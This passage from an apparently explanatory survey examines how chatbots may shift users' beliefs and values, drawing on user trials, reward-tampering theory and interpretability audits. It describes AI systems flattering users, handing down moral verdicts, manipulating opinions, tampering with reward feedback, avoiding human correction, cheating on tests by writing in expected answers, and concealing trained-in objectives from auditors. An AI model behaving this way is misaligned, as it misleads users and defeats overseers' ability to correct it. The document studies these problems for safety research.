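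Moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment and the greatest demand for future companionship, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. They found that newer models were warmer, and that the typical 2025 model was closer to the moderately warm version than to the warmest.

After a month of use, people with warm chatbots also became more inclined to think that AI in general really is conscious, by about 5 points, although most participants still thought it was not. One conversation had no such effect. This change in belief could affect how people apply their values. Someone who has always cared about anything that can suffer may start to care about chatbots without becoming more compassionate.

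Because of results like these, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* proposes judging an AI by how it behaves within a relationship where user and system keep influencing each other. A developer who collected enjoyment ratings only after the first session of this trial would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. Enjoyment ratings would not have shown the growing wish for companionship at all.

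### Four weeks of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation: personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

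Across all groups, loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent socialising. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change or whether something else did, such as a holiday or the weather.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and their average daily use ranged from about one minute to almost 28. People who were already getting lonelier may have used the chatbot more, so the correlation is weak evidence that heavy use causes harm.

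The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and the differences were small. At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but slightly less dependent.

That last result seems to contradict the British trial, in which people who talked about personal matters relied on the chatbot more. The comparison groups probably explain some of the difference. The British researchers compared personal conversations with debates about government policy, whereas Fang and colleagues compared them with conversations on any topic the participant chose, which may well have been personal too. Neither team asked participants about their values.

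### Moral verdicts from Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of distorted values in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. They used language models to classify and summarise the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

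To explain what they were looking for, the researchers describe someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about whether endangered species live there, which would distort her beliefs. It could draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her position, which would distort her actions. Or it could subtly pressure her, even though she knows all the facts, into believing that economic needs should override the forest, when that isn't what she really cares about. They call this last case value judgement distortion.

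A transcript rarely shows what somebody really cares about, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that potential exists when the user hands moral questions over to the AI. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks the AI whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on the AI's moral judgement and may say they trust no other.

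Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for distortion of | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | about 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At these rates, the sample contained about 700 severe cases in which users handed moral judgements to Claude. Problems of all three kinds were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

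Users typically asked Claude to judge someone they knew, often a partner. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative", or told the user to leave, without asking what the user thought love or commitment required. Users nearly always sought these judgements themselves and seldom disputed them. Conversations about distorted beliefs tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation, but moral judgements mostly stayed at the same level, with users returning to ask for another about the same relationship.

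The researchers then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Many of the distorted actions involved users sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. The users later regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of distorted value judgements in the main sample.

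They warn that this doesn't show it never happens, since people may regret a decision without returning to tell Claude. A deeper problem is that looking for regret would miss a user whose values had really changed because, like the novelist who no longer complains, she would have nothing to report.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share was below average where there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, partly because regret was often one of the signs used to identify distortion. Where users had adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average.

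Users choose whether to rate a conversation and rate it as a whole, so these figures can't show that they preferred the moral verdicts themselves. But the figures do suggest that ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, using this model to select answers didn't make such behaviour much more or less common.

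Among conversations that users rated, the share with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible explanation is that as models get better at ordinary tasks, users may submit fewer ratings about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

The classifications are also rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so this allows a good deal of disagreement. Asking for a moral opinion is also often harmless. People ask friends and priests whether they were wrong, and may understand their own values better afterwards. To distinguish that from distortion, researchers would need to follow the same person across many conversations and have a criterion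 for when influence is legitimate (see "Which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate?").

### Beliefs, intentions and values compared

None of these studies measured people's values before and after they used a chatbot, so they give no direct evidence of a lasting change in values. The evidence that chatbots change beliefs and intentions in the short term is much stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. The British trial comes closest to measuring a change in values, because a month of use changed the kind of relationship people said they wanted in future. That could be the start of a change in what they think friendship is for, or a preference that fades a few weeks after they stop using the chatbot.

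| Study | What it measured | Kind of change | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right; willingness to repair a relationship | Belief and intention | One reply or conversation |
| Chandra and colleagues | A simulated user's confidence in a false claim | Belief | 100 simulated rounds |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Enjoyment, attachment, wellbeing, demand for AI companions, views on AI consciousness | Preference, belief and attitude to AI | Four weeks |
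| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Feelings and behaviour | Four weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distorted beliefs, actions and value judgements | Belief, action and, indirectly, value | One conversation at a time |

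## Can "what people want" be defined so that an AI cannot exploit the definition?

If approval and engagement are poor proxies, developers could instead have a system optimise what people really want. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers have to define it by a process that reveals it, such as asking people, watching what they do, or predicting what they would conclude after reflection. A system that can influence this process can influence its own goal.

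Suppose the novelist's chatbot aims to give her the kind of feedback she really wants. If it asks her, it can ask just after a publisher has rejected her, when she will want comfort. If it watches which comments she acts on, it can make its criticism so vague that she acts only on the praise. If it predicts what she would want after thinking it over, its prediction may depend on what it assumes she would read in the meantime.

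### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and permanently adopts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 by a banker's standard, while medicine is worth only 1 by a doctor's.

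Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother also costs 1, whichever career is right.

| Action | Answer | Value by the banker's standard | Value by the doctor's standard | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | Banker | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | Doctor | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards, but a child who maximises the final score still asks the mother, because her answer sets the easier standard. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

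They call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. To make this exact, let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, and let e(*h*) be the average of the reward functions that are still possible after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

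Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

The child's process is riggable, since asking the mother always produces the banker's reward function and asking the father always produces the doctor's.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The world, μ, settles how likely each reward function R is to be the right one, and the system's history is only evidence about which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

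The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed and the child just didn't know what they thought. Asking either parent would then reveal an answer that was already settled.

A process can also be unriggable but influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is 50%, so the child can't change the odds. But when the parents disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks.

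A chess example shows how badly an unriggable process can go. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its side loses. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

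### What the theorems guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. So if a riggable process seems to behave well, that may be because of the particular rewards involved.

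They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, as long as they allow a large enough set of possible worlds. This guarantees that the system can't steer what it learns, but not that it learns what its designers meant. For example, when the parents answer independently and both happen to say "banker", the constructed process uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which doesn't match either parent's advice. The chess agent that deliberately loses its games must also have an uninfluenceable equivalent.

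The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money lies in one direction and a stethoscope in another. Each step lowers the agent's score by 0.1. The researchers count the mother's answer as correct, and the last column gives the scores of an agent built to pursue whatever she would say.

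| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it counts | Score by the mother's answer | Agent built to follow the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

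In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it could predict. In the second, it could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it asks neither, its learning process treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. Taking the money then earns half of 10, minus the penalty for a step. A chatbot would be doing much the same if it could predict the novelist's complaint and never gave her a chance to make it.

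### The envelope

The agent in the last column has a goal defined by what would have happened without its interference, a remedy that works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope that contains a reward function. If an agent is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. It can't influence its goal if it is told to maximise whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago, or whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on.

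An AI instructed to do what users will endorse a year from now could exploit the instruction by changing what they will endorse. To prevent this, the instruction could instead refer to what users would have endorsed in a year if the developer had never released the system.

This approach requires developers to get a great deal right in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Developers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Somebody also has to choose the baseline. The grid agent, for example, follows the mother only because the researchers chose a default policy of walking to her.

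### Feedback tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) looked for designs that would remove a system's incentive to tamper, however capable it became. They define feedback tampering as inappropriately influencing how people train or update a system's reward function. This includes changing the user's mind and avoiding a user who would correct the system.

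In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also reach two switches that set whether rocks and diamonds each count as +1 or −1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. If it delivers one diamond and two rocks, it scores 3, but by the user's standard it should score 1 − 2 = −1.

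One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by flipping a switch to be scored more generously later. However, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour has a reason to prevent the correction by avoiding the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. This agent neither touches the switches nor avoids the user. But it doesn't prepare for a change of goal, so it may leave itself unable to achieve the new one.

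This remedy only partly addresses the problem of changing people's values. It removes the agent's incentive to get a different reward function, but people are also part of the world that the present function scores. If that function rewards contented users, the agent can still score well by making users easier to content. Keeping today's standard also risks lock-in, which the section "Whose preferences should count when preferences change?" discusses.

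Another of their designs, direct learning, treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. That could still go wrong, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to specify how people's feedback depends on what they want. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may treat a sincere correction as uninformative.

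Counterfactual goals like the one in the envelope avoid that difficulty, but Everitt and colleagues point out that they can lead an agent to ignore real corrections. Suppose the chatbot teaches the novelist something true about dialogue, so she asks for a different kind of feedback. A system that served the preferences she would have had without it would keep giving her the same kind as before.

The researchers suggest combining the two approaches. An agent could use an uninfluenceable learning process, but plan as if nobody will ever replace that process. The agent would then have no reason to stop people from replacing the process, which partly answers the worry that people must get everything right in advance. All these results are theoretical, and they assume a fixed intended task. That assumption is reasonable for a task like collecting diamonds, but it leaves out much of the difficulty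 of serving a person whose values may change over the years.

### What people would want on reflection

Another approach is to aim at what people would want if they were better informed and wiser. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

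Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to humanity. A powerful AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also consider how they would have developed together. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when a person's wishes could turn out in many different ways. *Muddle* is high when those wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is high when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Fred's extrapolated wish for box B has a low distance because it would be easy to explain to him. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, his extrapolated views on how to program one would have a high distance, because he would need years of education to understand them. Spread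 would also be high, because different possible Freds would end up writing different programs.

The definition can be exploited through Fred's education, because somebody has to choose his lessons. Suppose two arguments bear on what the novelist wants. One is that writers need honest critics, which persuades her only while she trusts her writing group. The other is that writing groups are driven by envy, which persuades her only if she hasn't yet accepted the first argument. She ends up wanting criticism if she hears the argument for critics first, and praise if she hears the argument about envy first.

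Ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders. If just one order in a thousand leads to a conclusion that the system can easily satisfy, the system has more than 3,600 such orders to choose from, even if every argument is sound on its own. It could also choose which facts to include and when to stop.

CEV has one protection against this. If the AI starts from a record of people's minds made before it was switched on, it can't alter that record. Any remaining freedom is in the method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers choose the starting method, and that different starting methods might lead to different final ones, though they might also converge. He also saw that the AI's decisions would shape the future it was supposed to look ahead to, and said he was still working out how to avoid an infinite regress.

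Yudkowsky answers the worry about bad extrapolations in several ways. The AI would start with a method of extrapolation that only has to be good enough, and use it to work out which method people would prefer. If the extrapolation showed that people would reject the whole scheme, the AI would replace itself or shut down. Where spread and muddle were too high, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or stop rather than guess.

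He also wanted the AI to heed a "no" from people's distant future selves more readily than a "yes". If there were an 80% chance that those selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody now could understand, the AI wouldn't be justified in filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might be justified in stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, however, he moved his rules about agreement and influence, including this one, out of the required core, because they might make a poor starting method too hard to replace.

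Refusing to guess is a good answer to the novelist's two arguments if the AI tries both orders, because it would find that the results conflict and leave her alone. If it tries only one order, it will find no conflict. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes a similar method for all of humanity. The AI would consider all the states of reflective equilibrium that humanity might reach, in which people's principles and judgements fit together, and act on what has the most coherent support among them. Someone still has to decide which routes to reflective equilibrium to include and how much weight to give each.

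The shutdown rule has a related weakness, because it relies on the same method of extrapolation to predict whether people object, and that method may be faulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general version of this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, and finds it troubled by circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. He doubts that it can supply a single authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. If he is right, better prediction won't settle the choice between two ways of educating the novelist, because that choice is partly a decision about who she should become.

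### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Fred's box also suggests a more modest approach, in which a system might correct for the factual mistakes that lead people to give bad feedback, without extrapolating anyone's moral development. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, develops the theory behind this approach.

In a 2017 experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the evaluators approved. A system that assumed the evaluators knew what they were approving would conclude that people like hovering, while one that modelled the evaluators' beliefs could conclude that they like grasping and thought they were seeing it.

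Lang and Forré represent what an evaluator believes about an AI's behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength. For example, an evaluator might care about two features, grasping a ball and damaging it, and rate each video of the AI by what she believes happened.

| Video | Believed grasp | Believed damage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If *g* is the value she places on a full grasp and *d* the value she places on full damage, then 0.9*g* + 0.1*d* = 8 and 0.5*g* + 0.5*d* = 0, so *g* = 10 and *d* = −10. If the hand in video 1 was only hovering and damaged nothing, its behaviour was worth 0 by her own standards, although she gave it 8.

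The method cannot measure how much the evaluator cares about an outcome she never believes has happened. If the camera never shows damage and she always assumes there is none, *d* drops out of both equations, and we cannot tell from any number of such ratings whether she minds damage a little or a great deal. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity and show how it depends on the belief model.

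They also concede that nobody can model human beliefs exactly, because nobody has a list of the features people use. So they study models flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building these from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, but have not tested the idea.

This approach would help with the hurried evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, who approved wrong answers because they believed them to be right. A system with an accurate model of how readers respond to invented statistics could discount their approval. The approach would help much less with the novelist if her values themselves have changed. She may know that the chatbot is flattering her when it praises a weak chapter, and give it top marks because she now wants praise. With no false belief to correct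 for, the system would treat her rating as sound evidence of her values.

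## Can interpretability tools detect influence on people's values?

If the novelist's values have changed, her ratings won't reveal it. The experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that public tests and a model's own written reasoning can also miss harmful habits. Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so they have to study the finished model to find out.

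### Probes, features and directions

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Researchers have several ways to interpret these numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, usually from a single layer, to predict a label such as "persuaded" or "not persuaded". They need labelled examples, but not many. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used about 100 for each label in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* Researchers also need to recalibrate a probe for new material. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests worked about as well on later versions of a model as on the original, but a cut-off score chosen on one dataset did not suit another. On an independent set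 of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to text about regulation. Researchers don't have to label examples in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

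A steering direction is the difference between a model's average activations with and without some behaviour:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers. If they average (2, 4) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for plain ones, then v = (0, 3). The first number is no guide to flattery, but the second is. To score a new answer, researchers multiply its activation by v, number by number, and add up the results, so (5, 3) scores 9 and (5, 1) scores 3. They can also add v to the activations while the model is running:

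h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. If the model then flatters more, the direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

All these tools need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

### Honest agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise

A chatbot may agree with a user because the user is right or because agreement pleases people, and the answer can look the same in both cases. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two kinds of agreement look different inside a model. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and varied whether the user's claim was correct or mistaken (such as "18 − 12 is 5") and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered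 correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance couldn't explain why it agreed with a mistake.

They then measured how well a direction for each behaviour picked out examples of it, using AUROC. This is the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one model, Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for honest and sycophantic agreement was between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the early layers, which mostly represented agreement of any kind, and above 0.97 in the middle layers. Praise had a separate direction almost from the first layer.

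Steering gave similar results. Pushing Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in either of the other two behaviours averaged about 1 point. The pattern also held, though less clearly, on questions about popular misconceptions and in longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. A developer who stops a model from agreeing with users' mistakes may therefore leave its flattery unchanged, and a single score for "sycophancy" could hide this.

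Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate deserved from undeserved praise, the distinction that matters to the novelist. They also relied on questions the model could answer correctly, and there is no correct answer to how much a writer should care about honest criticism.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published a method from Anthropic that automates the search for directions. A researcher describes a character trait in ordinary language, and the software generates contrasting responses, filters them and computes a direction called a persona vector. The traits they tested included sycophancy.

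*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the method, describes several uses for persona vectors. Developers can monitor a trait while the model is running, or add the vector during training so that the model doesn't have to acquire the trait to fit the data. They can also measure how far each training example would push the model towards the trait, which catches some examples that ordinary content filters miss. This last use seems the most relevant here, because a developer could screen conversations with thumbs-up ratings before training on them.

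In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had made without sycophancy in mind. They gave two models 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. On average, vectors for three critical roles reduced the preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2, and 98% as much in Qwen 3. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen 3 still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims.

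The role vectors pointed in almost entirely different directions from the vector built to target sycophancy. So the fact that a vector reduces sycophancy is weak evidence that researchers have found its source. In Qwen, even random vectors reduced sycophancy somewhat, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way.

### Auditing models for hidden aims

The researchers in those studies knew which behaviour they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. To test how well auditors do without this knowledge, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an exercise in 2025 with a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

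Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the exercise with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. In one example, the agent used the interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

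A broader test was less encouraging for interpretability. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each extra tool.

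| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Having the model finish varied replies that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model, without reading its activations. Tools that work inside the model helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. For those models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering did particularly badly, partly because it led models to admit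 to faults they didn't have.

The tool often found the right evidence, but the AI investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this gap between tools and AI investigators as an unsolved problem, although human auditors have used such tools successfully. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators improve.

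Several of the 14 behaviours resemble the ones that approval training encourages. The investigator reliably found flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond by chatting with the model, because these behaviours show up in ordinary answers. Chatting revealed deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts, compared with 41 when the investigator could read test conversations that another AI tool had already held with the model. Behaviours that models develop without being deliberately given them may be harder to find, because the researchers implanted these 14 through narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces.

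### Why influence on values is harder to detect than lying

Interpretability tools have had some success in detecting dishonesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage and also catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. When a model lies, its statement conflicts with information elsewhere in its activations, and a probe can look for that conflict. A model may influence people's values without any such conflict.

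A system can steer people with true statements. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that misled users just by choosing which real evidence to report, and a lie detector would not have flagged any of its sentences. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others read cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone, and it still changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance. On health, it did no better than the cards at changing minds and was less likely than they were to strengthen opinions people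 already held.

In the policy conversations, 8.8% of that version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. So the experiment doesn't prove that honest selection alone changed people's minds, but it suggests that a rule against deception still allows a good deal of influence.

A model can learn a habit in training without representing it internally as a plan. If ratings have made a chatbot more likely to praise users, its activations may contain nothing that corresponds to an aim of making them dependent on praise. A probe could still detect the praise, but it would detect the same thing in a chatbot that encourages a nervous beginner for good reasons.

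Another limitation is that the harm happens to the person, outside the model that these tools examine. Suppose the novelist and another writer send identical messages and receive identical replies. The other writer dismisses the flattery, while the novelist leaves her writing group. The model's activations would be the same in both conversations, so no tool that reads only those activations could show which writer had changed.

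Data from Akbulut and colleagues show that a model's behaviour is a poor predictor of its effect on people. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained one, more than three times the rate in the version without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' opinions about policy. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds.

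The behaviour may also appear with only a few users, as it did when Williams and colleagues made 2% of their simulated users gameable. One of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* was to give only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that read or altered activations helped. These tools mostly worked on activations from 50 general questions, probably none of which triggered the behaviour. When the investigator could have the models write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of them, because those models invented users from that company.

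Finally, a probe for manipulation needs labelled examples of manipulation. Jaipersaud and colleagues had a person and a language model sort attempts at persuasion into appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. Their agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both used the three labels equally often, they agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement on whether somebody was persuaded was much higher, at 0.80, though in a different set of conversations. It is surely harder to label whether an influence was wrongful than whether it was emotional.

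Only the case of the two writers is a limit in principle. Better tools, wider tests and clearer definitions could reduce the other difficulties.

### What a model must know about its user

If a chatbot treats vulnerable users differently, its activations must contain some information that distinguishes them from other users. Work by Jaipersaud and colleagues suggests that researchers could read this information. They trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed conversations written by another model. They then tested the probes on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. The probes estimated whether the listener was being persuaded, as well as personality traits such as agreeableness.

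In one conversation, the probe's estimate of the chance of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused to donate. It rose again when the two people wished each other a nice day, because the probe scored politeness as persuasion. Another probe seems to have scored a person as less agreeable because they asked for clarification. The model was also only reading these conversations, so the study doesn't show that a model uses such information when it tries to persuade someone.

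Barez and colleagues caution against inferring too much from finding information inside a model. A chatbot that tracks a user's weaknesses isn't necessarily exploiting them, since a good tutor also keeps track of whether a student is confused or easily discouraged. To show exploitation, an auditor would have to change what the model represents about the user and see whether the advice gets worse. Steering, which alters a model's internal activations, might make this possible. Williams and colleagues did it by changing the input instead, giving their model two descriptions of the same restaurant owner.

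This reply works best for influence aimed at particular people, which is also where ordinary tests do worst. It doesn't help with a chatbot that flatters everyone, because such flattery requires no knowledge of the user. But it is fairly easy to find that kind of flattery by talking to the chatbot.

Interpretability tools can also suggest where to look without establishing what a model does. In *AuditBench*, one set of models was sceptical of AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to AI governance, so the investigator knew what to ask about and succeeded in 8 attempts. With some of the other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

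A probe that is often wrong can still help reviewers find harmful influence. Suppose that such influence occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and that a probe catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 57 of the flagged conversations is harmful, so a flag is no basis for accusing anyone. But a reviewer who reads flagged conversations will find harmful ones about 18 times as often as a reviewer who picks conversations at random.

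### Measuring people instead

Researchers could run a long randomised study of users' values, like the one outlined earlier for social media feeds, instead of examining the model. Of the approaches discussed here, only this one could show that the chatbot had changed the novelist's values.

Akbulut and colleagues measured people directly, but each participant had only one conversation, and the questions were about opinions and choices, not values. Their results also varied by subject and country, with India differing especially widely from the other two countries, so a developer can't test one group and assume that others will react the same way. Researchers also can't ethically do participants serious harm knowingly, so the experiments used small sums of money and made-up investment funds and supplements.

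Surveys are also bad at detecting harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 20 points on a 100-point scale of some value and doesn't affect the rest. The average moves by only 0.4 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they knew which 2% to study, they would need fewer than 20 in each group.

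| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | A known kind of behaviour, in every conversation, as it happens | Influence that nobody has labelled |
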